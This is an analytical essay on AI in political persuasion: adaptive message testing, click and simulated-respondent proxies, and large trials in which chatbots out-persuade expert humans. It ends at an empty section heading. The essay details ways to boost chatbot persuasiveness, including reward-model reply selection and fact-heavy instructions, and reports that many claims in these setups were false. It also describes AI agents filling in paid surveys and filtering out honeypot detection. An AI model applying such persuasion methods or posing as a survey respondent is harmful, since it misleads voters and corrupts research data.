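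Adaptive allocation also saves subjects. Suppose the campaign makes 24 free ads and divides half of its 100,000 subjects among them. It then drops the 12 ads with the worst results and divides the other half of the subjects among the remaining 12. The expected effect would be 1.73 points if the campaign never dropped the ad that would have won. The campaign would drop that ad about one time in twenty, so the true figure is slightly lower. The gain over testing twelve ads in one batch is about 0.04 points, roughly half the gain from free writing.

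Offer-Westort and colleagues also found modest gains. They simulated tests of nine messages on 1,000 people in ten batches. When one message succeeded 20 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, Thompson sampling found the best one in 97 percent of tests, compared with 91 percent for equal groups. When a second message succeeded 18 percent of the time, the figures were 72 and 64 percent. When the best message succeeded 11 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, they were 19 and 18 percent, and Thompson sampling gave a less precise estimate of the best message's success rate than equal groups did. Adaptive allocation helps least when the messages are hard to tell apart, as they usually are with political ads.

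Adaptive allocation has a different benefit when the test subjects are also the people the sender wants to reach. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, describe a test at Meta of 50 versions of a promotional email, sent to 5.1 million people. They then used the results to simulate smaller tests. In simulations with 100,000 recipients and 40 versions, adaptive and equal allocation both found an email better than the best human-written one essentially every time, but adaptive allocation lost about 65 percent fewer opens to weaker emails. That reduction would matter to a campaign testing on a platform, but hardly to one testing on a few thousand paid survey takers, who are a very small part of the electorate.

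Because AI can write a new message at any time, a campaign may also want to add messages while a test is running. Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026) think that coming up with things to test "is no longer the bottleneck", and in *Always-On Experimentation* they designed a test for this situation. The experimenter can add or drop messages in response to the results so far, while limiting the expected share of ineffective messages among those declared effective. Every phase includes a control group and assigns people afresh, so that a change in public mood isn't mistaken for an effect of the newest message. As a similar safeguard for ordinary adaptive tests, EGAP suggests assigning some of the subjects in every period by fixed proportions. These methods help prevent errors, but each new message must still be shown to people.

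### If a few messages are exceptional

The model assumes a bell curve, in which messages far better than average are extremely rare, but some kinds of innovation do not follow one. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) reports that most tested changes to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, did almost nothing, while a few outliers produced a large share of the gains. The curve that fits these effects has fat tails, meaning that extreme values are common, so common here that its standard deviation is infinite. When tails are fat, an analyst should shrink small effects heavily, because they are probably luck, but very large ones only a little, because they are probably real.

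Fat tails also change how a campaign should divide its subjects among tests. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) shows that a few large tests are best when the tails are thin enough. When the tails are very fat, it is better to try many ideas in small tests, which are enough to reveal a huge success.

Suppose, for example, that one ad in fifty moves vote choice by 4.1 points, while the rest average 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The overall mean and standard deviation are still 1.18 and 0.47. If ads cost $15,000 each and subjects $2.50, the campaign should make about eleven ads, and the winning ad's expected effect is roughly 1.7 points. If ads are free, it should test about fifty, and the expected effect rises to roughly 2.6 points. Free writing is then worth about ten times as much as it was under the bell curve, even though subjects cost the same. But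 even with free ads, the campaign would air an exceptional ad a little less than half the time, and otherwise one barely better than average.

The evidence from elections can't rule this out. If one in fifty of the 189 ads from the 2020 races below the presidency were exceptional, there would be about four. With 348 people per ad, the sampling error is about 1.3 points even with good baseline questions, so about two ordinary ads would look just as good by chance. To find out whether exceptional ads exist, researchers would have to retest the leading ones on many more people.

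Lee and colleagues compared 50 emails by how often people opened them, which is easier to measure than a change in opinion. Humans wrote 10 of the emails, and a language model wrote the other 40 by reworking those 10. People opened the best AI email 45 percent more often than the best human one, and the top six were all AI-written. But because there were four times as many AI emails, the top six would all have been AI-written about a quarter of the time even if AI and human emails had been equally good. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human one. The test is better evidence for trying many versions than for AI being the better writer.

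The test also shows why the campaign couldn't just use a model to choose an email. Lee and colleagues had trained one on the results of past experiments to predict which emails would do best. The email it ranked first finished 43rd, and it had ranked the winner 19th. It was more useful for narrowing the field, since its top 30 included five of the six emails that beat the best human-written one.

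### If the messages are too alike

The model also assumes that the messages' true effects are independent. Those of fifty rewrites of one argument are not, because if the argument is weak, all fifty will probably be weak. If the variants' true effects have a correlation of ρ, the spread that testing can exploit shrinks from t to t√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it. The best plan with free writing is then to test seven or eight variants, and the winner's expected effect is 1.34 points, compared with 1.59 for six independent ads at $15,000 each. A correlation of 0.2 is enough to cancel the improvement from free writing.

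A campaign's human-made ads can be alike too. When Hewitt and colleagues compared ads only with others in the same experiment, the estimated spread in the 2020 races below the presidency fell from 0.47 to 0.37. With the lower figure, making writing free raises the winner's effect from 1.46 to 1.52 points. More polishing is unlikely to make up for a lack of variety. In a separate check, Lee and colleagues had a language model rewrite ads in several rounds, guided by one scoring model, and judged the results with another. The first round improved the ads, but the second and third made them worse.

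The best evidence on how much machine-written political messages differ in persuasiveness comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They tested 720 short messages from 24 language models on 25,982 Americans, covering ten policy issues. The average message moved attitudes by 5.8 points. Even after allowing for differences between models and between issues, the spread was 3.4 points, or 59 percent of the average. For the ads in the example above, the figure is 40 percent. Some of this spread is useless to a campaign, because the weaker models sometimes wrote incoherent or off-topic messages that persuaded nobody, which increased the spread without making the best messages any better.

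A large spread also makes testing much cheaper. If policy messages really differ by 3.4 points, a test of twelve messages needs only about 1,900 people, at a cost of less than $5,000, to be as reliable as the test of twelve ads on 100,000. If half of that spread comes from failed messages, the test needs about 7,600 people, at a cost of $19,000. Twelve professionally made videos would cost $180,000. Production could therefore be by far the largest expense for a group that wants to change minds about a policy, and free production would remove most of the bill.

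## Can clicks or simulated people replace paid respondents?

In the example above, a campaign gained more from cutting the price of a test subject to 25 cents than from getting its ads for free. Clicks or simulated respondents might cost that little, but neither measures how much each message persuades real voters, which is what the campaign wants to know.

A cheap measure can still help to choose a message if the messages that score well on it also tend to persuade. Let r be the correlation, across a campaign's messages, between the cheap score and the true effect on opinion. If the score has no sampling error of its own, the best-scoring of K messages has an expected effect of

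m + r × t × M(K),

with m, t and M(K) as in the previous section. The table applies this to 50 free ads with the average and spread of the 2020 races below the presidency. In the last column, the campaign uses the cheap measure only to cut the 50 ads to 12, then tests those 12 on 100,000 paid respondents for $250,000.

| Correlation r | Chance of picking the better of two ads | Winner's effect, cheap measure alone | Winner's effect, cheap measure then survey |
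|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.18 | 1.68 |
| 0.15 | 55% | 1.34 | 1.76 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.71 | 1.90 |

The cheap measure needs a correlation of about 0.47 to replace the $250,000 survey completely. With a much lower correlation, it is still useful as a first filter. Even a useless filter does no harm, because the 12 ads it picks are as good as 12 picked at random. A group that can't afford a survey has even less reason to insist on a high correlation. At 0.3, it gets an ad worth 1.50 points, which would otherwise take about $65,000 of interviews to find.

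### Writing ads from click data

Meta has used clicks to train a language model to write ads, which goes further than using them to choose among finished ads. Advertisers on Facebook often run several texts under the same picture. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) paired past ads that differed only in their text and marked the one with the higher click rate as better. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a program that scores ad text. A small language model, Llama 2 Chat, then wrote new versions of ads, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. A penalty on length kept the ads from growing steadily longer.

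Meta tested AdLlama, a model that writes ad text, for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good ads. Click rates were 6.7 percent higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3 clicks per hundred views instead of 3.1. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase is wide, from less than 1 percent to about 13 percent. Advertisers with AdLlama also created more text variants, an average of 19.9 each instead of 16.8, but they didn't create more ads.

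Some of the improvement could come from those extra variants, because Meta's delivery system favours whichever variants are doing best and had more to choose from. The test also compared AdLlama with another AI writer, so it does not show how much better AdLlama is than a human. Still, Meta improved its ad writer without paying respondents.

Small advertisers would find this hard to copy because clicks are rare. By the usual statistical standard, distinguishing a click rate of 3.1 percent from one of 3.3 percent takes about 110,000 views of each version. At $10 per thousand views, each version would cost $1,100 to test. Surveying that many people would cost $275,000, so testing with ads is much cheaper for advertisers whose goal is clicks, but a local group with a few hundred dollars still can't test much.

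Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company, ran into this problem on a much larger scale. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model write new titles for a million products and tested them against the human-written titles for two weeks. When they trained a model on 50,000 pairs in which the AI title had won, its titles beat the human ones only 42.1 percent of the time. They attributed this to noise. Few products had many views, and at a 3 percent click rate even 500 views bring only about 15 clicks, give or take four. Models trained on products with at most 100 views picked the better of two titles 52.3 percent of the time, barely above chance, compared with 57.6 percent for models trained on products with more than 500 views.

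Generating more titles per product did not solve the problem either. It raised the chance that at least one AI title beat the human one, but the titles became more repetitive and a smaller share of them won. The team did better by having the model imitate a varied stock of successful titles and giving more weight to results that held up in a duplicate test. The final system raised click rates by 1.11 percent and revenue per thousand views by 1.02 percent over human titles.

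### What a click leaves out

The revenue figure is some evidence that clicks track what a shop cares about, but if sellers pay the platform per click, its revenue would rise with clicks regardless of what shoppers bought. Jiang and colleagues used the click rate as a proxy for purchases because purchases are too rare to measure well. A political campaign is worse off than either company because the ballot is secret, so it can never check its clicks against votes.

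An ad's effect on clicks is likely to differ from its effect on opinions. The people most likely to click on a candidate's ad already support the candidate, and an ad that pleases them may not persuade anyone undecided. Opponents may click because an ad annoys them. In Facebook's 2010 turnout experiment, showing friends' faces increased both clicks and voting, but it increased clicks much more. With persuasive ads, the two effects may not even go in the same direction.

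Click rates can also mislead because, as Braun and Schwartz found, platforms' A/B tests show each ad to a different mix of users. Suppose 5 percent of young users would click on ad A and 4 percent on ad B, while among older users the figures are 2 percent and 1.5 percent. Ad A is better with both groups. But if the algorithm gives 80 percent of A's views to older users and 80 percent of B's to young users, A gets a click rate of 2.6 percent and B gets 3.5 percent. The campaign would drop its better ad, and a larger test would make it more confident in that choice.

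The same error can get into a model trained on past ads. Meta's training pairs had the same image and targeting settings, but different kinds of people may still have seen the two texts. If so, the reward model partly learned differences between audiences. Alibaba avoided this by showing each product's titles to users with equal probability. Ordinary advertisers on Meta can't do this.

A platform could also run the whole loop live, with an adaptive experiment choosing the kind of message and a language model writing it. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial of this approach, which sent people daily messages encouraging them to exercise. The trial lasted four weeks and had 54 active participants, mostly students. Each day the system randomly used one of five methods. A "bandit", an algorithm for adaptive experiments,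 could pick one of four persuasive techniques, such as stressing the benefits of exercise or comparing the person with others. The message was either a fixed template or written by a language model.

People rated the helpfulness of each message from 1 to 5. Templates averaged 2.62 when the system picked the technique at random and 2.76 when the bandit picked it. Messages from the language model averaged 3.79 with or without the bandit's adaptive choice of technique. Without the bandit, the language model stressed the benefits of exercise 60 to 70 percent of the time. People also rated this technique highest, so the bandit may have had little room to improve the model's choices. The trial was small, though, and after adjustment for other factors the data are compatible with a gain from the bandit of almost half a point. Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), who describe the same trial in *Tailored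 Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, point out that bandits often need large samples.

Song and colleagues also looked for a change in motivation, which was the purpose of the messages. They found no clear change among the 28 people who completed the questionnaire before and after. Agreement that exercise is a waste of time rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. The final survey fell in the exam period, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Still, a campaigner who optimised these messages for ratings would have judged the language model a success without knowing whether anyone was more inclined to exercise.

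### Asking a model instead

The best-known test of simulated respondents is Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers described a person to GPT-4, showed it the same material the real participants saw, and asked how that person would answer. Repeating this for many imaginary people in each group gave a simulated treatment effect. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as the pooled forecasts of human judges did. This also held for studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 from an earlier version of the work.

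A campaign cannot use 0.85 in the table above, because that correlation measures how well the model distinguishes larger effects from smaller ones across dozens of unrelated experiments, where some effects must be far larger than others. Suppose those effects had a standard deviation of 5 points. A correlation of 0.85 would then imply a typical error of about 3 points, which hardly matters when distinguishing a 10-point effect from no effect. Among ads with a spread of 0.47 points, the same error would reduce the correlation to 0.15. The actual correlation is probably higher, because errors that affect all of a candidate's ads equally don't change their ranking. But for r to reach 0.47, the error in comparing one ad with another must be less than about 0.9 points.

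Ashokkumar and colleagues' second archive is closer to the campaign's problem because it consists of 15 megastudies, experiments that test many treatments side by side on the same outcome. The correlations were lower in this archive, though still comparable with those of pooled expert forecasters. Matching experts is not a high standard in politics, given how badly practitioners predicted which messages would work.

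GPT-4 also overestimated the effects, by about a factor of two according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Doubling every effect doesn't change their ranking, so this error wouldn't mislead a campaign that only wants the best ad. But a campaign that used the simulated effects to choose a survey's sample size would recruit only a quarter of the people it needed.

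Other studies find that models can often predict the direction of an effect. In Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated people reproduced the findings of three foreign-policy experiments on individuals, and in group discussions the simulated effects had the right direction in five of six comparisons. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78 percent accuracy on 276 field experiments from the economics literature, with worse results on subjects such as ethnicity and social norms. This is of little use to a campaign, which already expects nearly all its ads to help a little and needs to know which one helps most.

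None of these studies tests whether a model can rank political messages whose effects differ by less than a point. The Swayable archive could provide a rough test, but its measurements are so noisy that even a perfect forecast of the 189 ads from down-ballot races in 2020 would correlate at only about 0.34 with the measured effects. A forecast that correlated at 0.5 with the true effects would correlate at about 0.17 with the measured ones, with a standard error of 0.07. That would be enough to show that a simulation predicted better than chance, but not whether it could replace the survey.

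### Realistic answers, wrong effects

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that realistic answers are a bad guide to how well a simulation estimates effects, though a campaign without experimental results might otherwise rely on them. They simulated 59,508 real participants from 62 countries in a test of 11 messages and exercises about climate change. The models' answers were about as close to the real individuals' answers as the predictions of simple regressions were, but the models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points on average, twice the regressions' error.

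Trying to make the simulated answers more realistic often made the estimated effects less accurate. When Li and Ji gave the models sample answers from similar real people, the simulated answers got closer to the real ones, but the error in the estimated effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For one model, the error in the estimated effect on people's environmental actions rose from 8 points to 44.

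Actions were consistently the hardest outcome to predict. Belief in climate change and action on it had a correlation of only 0.11 among the real participants, but 0.39 among the simulated ones. The models apparently overestimated how often persuaded people go on to act. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite case, the predicted attitudes generally moved in the right direction, but the predicted actions followed no consistent pattern. The three models were small and are now old, and current ones may do better. But a survey can measure attitudes, while an election depends on whether people act on them, so a simulation that exaggerates the link between the two is a poor substitute for a field experiment. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* also notes that simulated results have low correlations with the results of field experiments and with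 differences in effect between demographic groups.

Work on belief change has given similar results. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which people rated a political statement, saw how others had rated it, and could then change their own rating. They built "digital twins" of 341 participants from demographic details and personality scores, and ran them on 12 models. The models changed their ratings more than the people did, and 11 of the 12 followed the group more closely. The twins that changed their ratings only weakly matched the people who did. Participants saw other people's ratings and no persuasive message, so the experiment is indirect evidence about ads. It suggests that simulated voters will be too easy to persuade, and that a campaign should not rely on them to identify persuadable voters. A study reported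 in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also found that digital twins don't yet reproduce the views of the people they model.

### Training the simulation on real tests

Simulations become much more accurate when researchers train them on the results of past experiments. The clearest case uses headlines from Upworthy, a news site that showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article between 2013 and 2015. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took the most clearly different pair of headlines from each test and asked models which one had got more clicks. A small model with 8 billion parameters was right 53.7 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 5.5, a current Anthropic model, was right 72.1 percent of the time. After training on the clicks from earlier tests, the small model's accuracy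 rose to 86.5 percent.

The untrained small model tended to choose headlines phrased as questions, which real readers clicked on less. This looks like the familiar difference between what people say they like and what they do. A much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, also beat every untrained model after Jung and An trained it on clicks, so the training data mattered far more than model size.

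The scores would be lower on the choices a campaign actually faces. Jung and An left out pairs with no clear winner, and in one of their examples the better headline got more than four times as many clicks as the other. The small trained model picked the best of all the headlines tested on an article, usually about four, 46 percent of the time. Its advantage also depended on the behaviour being predicted. Models trained on text alone did little better than chance at predicting how long people would watch a video.

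Training such a model to predict persuasion would require a comparable archive of persuasion tests. Jung and An had almost 5,000 pairs with a clear winner, while Swayable had only 617 ads, and most of its tests were too small to identify the winner. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, assembled a broader set of 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. Their trained model matched the distribution of human answers 36 percent better in studies left out of its training. This made the simulated answers more realistic, but Li and Ji found that realism is only weakly related to accuracy about effects.

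For now, the case for using simulations alongside people is stronger than the case for replacing people with them. Simulations can filter messages before a survey, as in the last column of the table. Zhu and colleagues recommend using them to choose what to test on human groups, and Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Such a filter would also work for harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to be vaccinated against COVID. As Bickley points out, a model that refuses to write such posts might still rank them.

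Researchers can also combine simulated and real answers in one estimate. They have a model predict everyone's answers, interview some real people, and use the real answers to correct the model's errors. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka work out when this gives more precise results and how to divide a budget between people and predictions. They prefer it to replacing people, which they call unreliable in their abstract. If the predictions are free and have a correlation of c with real people's answers, the researcher needs at best a fraction 1 − c² of the original sample. In Proma and colleagues' experiment, the best model's correlation with people's initial opinions was 0.31, which would save at most about 10 percent of the interviews, compared with the 75 percent saved by good baseline questions in the earlier examples.

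### AI agents in the survey panel

Language models could also make paid respondents more expensive. Someone paid to take online surveys can have an AI agent fill them in and collect the same money for less work. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial browser agents, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, in 270 attempts to fill in surveys. Some agents refused on the grounds that surveys ask for personal opinions. On one version of the survey, Perplexity's agent finished seven of 30 attempts, but it always selected the option saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid using AI.

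Someone cheating with better tools would be harder to catch. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends honeypots, which are questions or instructions that software can read but people cannot see. It adds that most advanced agents already filter out text with suspicious formatting. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reaches the conclusion stated in its title. An agent that someone runs on their own computer may lack the restrictions of a commercial product.

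Researchers disagree about how common AI-assisted survey responses are. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (2026) suggests that most data are still uncontaminated, but that researchers seldom reject AI-assisted submissions. Even a little contamination could matter to a campaign, because the effects it is trying to measure are so small. If agents that ignore the message make up a tenth of the sample, the campaign needs 23 percent more respondents to detect the same effect.

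Agents that do read the message could distort the results more, and the campaign would still pay human rates for their responses. Suppose they make up 5 percent of the sample and respond 10 points more strongly to ad A than to ad B. This alone would put A half a point ahead, which is more than the whole spread of effects in the 2020 races below the presidency.

Panels can check identities, interview people by video or recruit them offline, all of which cost money. If such checks doubled the price of a respondent to $5, the campaign with free ads and $250,000 would find an ad with an expected effect of about 1.58 points, almost the same as the 1.59 it got when it paid $15,000 for each ad and $2.50 for each respondent.

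## How persuasive are language models when people agree to listen?

So far, the language models in these calculations have written ads or predicted how people would respond to them. A model can also argue with each voter in a text conversation and answer that person's objections. The value of these conversations to a campaign depends on *a*, the term in the cost formula for the treatment effect among people who receive the message. In recent trials, a conversation about a policy moved opinion by about 10 to 14 points on a 100-point scale when researchers asked immediately afterwards. More than half of the change had disappeared a month later.

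### Size, training and facts

The largest trials come from a team led by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. People rated a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared these participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

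Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion 2.9 points more. For the larger GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. A conversation therefore moved opinion about one and a half times as much as a message, though it took nine minutes and a message takes about one minute to read.

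Hackenburg and colleagues then separated the things that might make one model more persuasive than another.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| A reward model chooses the replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A reward model chooses the replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |

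The first row measures model size by the computing used in initial training. The gain of 1.6 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 2.1) was similar among open models, which anyone can download and modify, after the researchers gave them all the same conversational training. But the two versions of GPT-4o differed mainly in post-training, which is whatever a developer does to a model after initial training, and the gap between them was larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing.

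The team also built a reward model like the one Meta used for ad text, but trained it to predict changes in opinion instead of clicks. At each turn the language model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it scored as most persuasive. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The team also trained open models to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations, but this gained almost nothing. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) did report a gain of 0.30 standard deviations from imitation in a small trial of written texts, but this was relative to a model trained on conspiracy websites, which is a low standard.

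The simulations in the previous section lacked a good predictor of persuasion because no archive of ad tests was large enough to train one. The reward model fills that gap. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations, which would cost about $140,000 at $2.50 each, though nine minutes of someone's time usually costs more than $2.50. But a sender would pay only once, and could then use the model to choose among replies on many issues without recruiting anyone else.

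The team also compared eight persuasion strategies by changing the model's instructions. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it just to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with an effect about 0.3 points larger.

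Many of those claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of claims as accurate overall, but instructing the newer GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

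With the best combination of model, instructions and training, the estimated effect was 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. The researchers chose the combination using some of the data and measured its effect on the rest, so selecting the best performer should not have inflated these estimates. About 30 percent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate.

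### Candidates and campaign ads

Policy opinions are easier to move than votes. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates (*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, 2025). In all three countries, the conversations moved voters towards the candidate they liked less (Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). The summary of a podcast episode with David Rand, a senior author, puts the shift among opposing voters at 3 to 10 points (Scaling Laws' *The Persuasion Machine*, 2026).

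The average presidential ad in the Swayable archive moved vote choice by 0.85 points across all viewers, including those who already supported the candidate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' best combination, opponents moved about 1.6 times as much as the average person. If the same ratio applies to candidates, the low end of Rand's range corresponds to about 1.8 points across all voters, about twice the effect of an ad. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the models had this effect without hiding their purpose.

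Chen, Kalla and Le made a fairer comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* by testing chatbots and an ad in the same experiment. In August 2025 they assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a short video of a person arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state tuition, or talk with one of four chatbots that argued the same thing. The chatbots raised the share of people in favour by 20.3 percentage points, and the video raised it by 13.5. The standard errors were about 1 point, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which used older models, found no difference.

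The chatbots argued against raising the minimum wage and moved opinion by 13.6 points. The video for that issue failed to play, so Chen, Kalla and Le substituted a result from the earlier study, which was 5.9 points after adjusting for differences between the samples.

These are changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they aren't directly comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' points. They also depend heavily on the topic, since a person talking into a camera about tuition fees moved opinion far more than professional ads move votes. A forecast should therefore use the ratio of the chatbot's effect to the video's, which was 1.5 on immigration and 2.3 on the minimum wage, rather than the 20 points. The chatbot's advantage is partly due to the extra time people spent with it. The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot wrote 614 words, which take two or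 three minutes to read, not counting time spent typing replies, so the video may have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

In November 2025 Chen, Kalla and Le tested newer models on 6,157 people, this time having the models always argue against the person's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion by 18.7 points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. Both studies included Grok 4, so progress can be measured relative to it. On the minimum wage, the newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gained an average of 3 points relative to Grok in three months, with a standard error of about 2. This suggests the newer models were more persuasive, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

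### Against professional persuaders

Until recently, people and language models seemed about equally persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found a difference of only 0.02 standard deviations. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and nine of their twelve comparisons used versions of GPT-3 or GPT-4.

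More recent models beat even skilled people at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The best persuaders in each group could win up to £1,000.

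| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have written at each point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasion was within the margin of error. In the first two experiments, no human's estimated effect was as large as the AI average of 13.9 points.

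The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The experiment also prevented people from pasting in text. A campaign's staff could do so, and with a good file of prepared arguments they might come closer to matching the AI.

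### Where the trials disagree

Chen, Kalla and Le gave their models the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, and found no overall benefit. The instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. In August, they had also made an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, less persuasive.

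To find out why, Chen, Kalla and Le had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten techniques. GPT-5 without the fact-heavy instructions often urged people to do something specific, such as calling their state representative, and opinions shifted more in conversations with more of this urging. Citing sources and numbers had no clear association with persuasion. These ratings can't show whether the urging caused the shifts, because a chatbot may suggest calling a representative only once the person is already starting to agree.

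The topics may also explain part of the disagreement. Hackenburg and colleagues averaged over 707 issues, many of them presumably unfamiliar. Chen, Kalla and Le used two well-known issues, and people had probably already heard many of the facts about them. In the trial against human experts, the AI's lead was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, at 7.0 points compared with 5.4.

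A campaign would therefore have to test instructions on the model it planned to use. In the August study, the eight combinations of model and instructions had an average effect of 16.6 points, with a spread of about 1.8 after subtracting sampling error. By the formula for choosing among messages, a perfect test would find a combination about 2.6 points better than average, a gain of 16 percent. For eight ads from the 2020 races below the presidency, the gain would be 57 percent. Testing still helps with chatbots, but a campaign that skips it loses proportionally less than it would with ads.

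The evidence on model size also looks inconsistent. In the earlier study of 720 written messages, larger models brought sharply diminishing returns, and most of their advantage came from staying coherent and on topic, which every current model can do. In conversations, each tenfold increase in computing added 1.6 points, perhaps because conversation gives larger models objections to answer. But the steady gains appeared mainly among open models. Among commercial models, the estimate was 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to 1.9), so even in conversation there is only weak evidence that the largest models gain from further size.

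### From opinions to actions

Campaigns want votes, donations and signatures, and a change of opinion may not produce any of them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversations with models could persuade British adults to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

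The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second study. With so few combinations and strategies, these correlations are very uncertain, and a true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with both.

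The results for individual strategies are better evidence. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures. It added 16.2 points to signing, compared with 23.7 points when the model could combine every technique. A campaign that chose its strategy by measuring opinion could therefore lose about a third of the signatures it might have gained.

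Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it. Winning an election can require changing both opinions and behavior, because someone who changes their mind about a candidate still has to vote.

In one test from the trial against experts, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. In this test the AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so information can prompt people to act when it is about the action itself.

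### How quickly the effect fades

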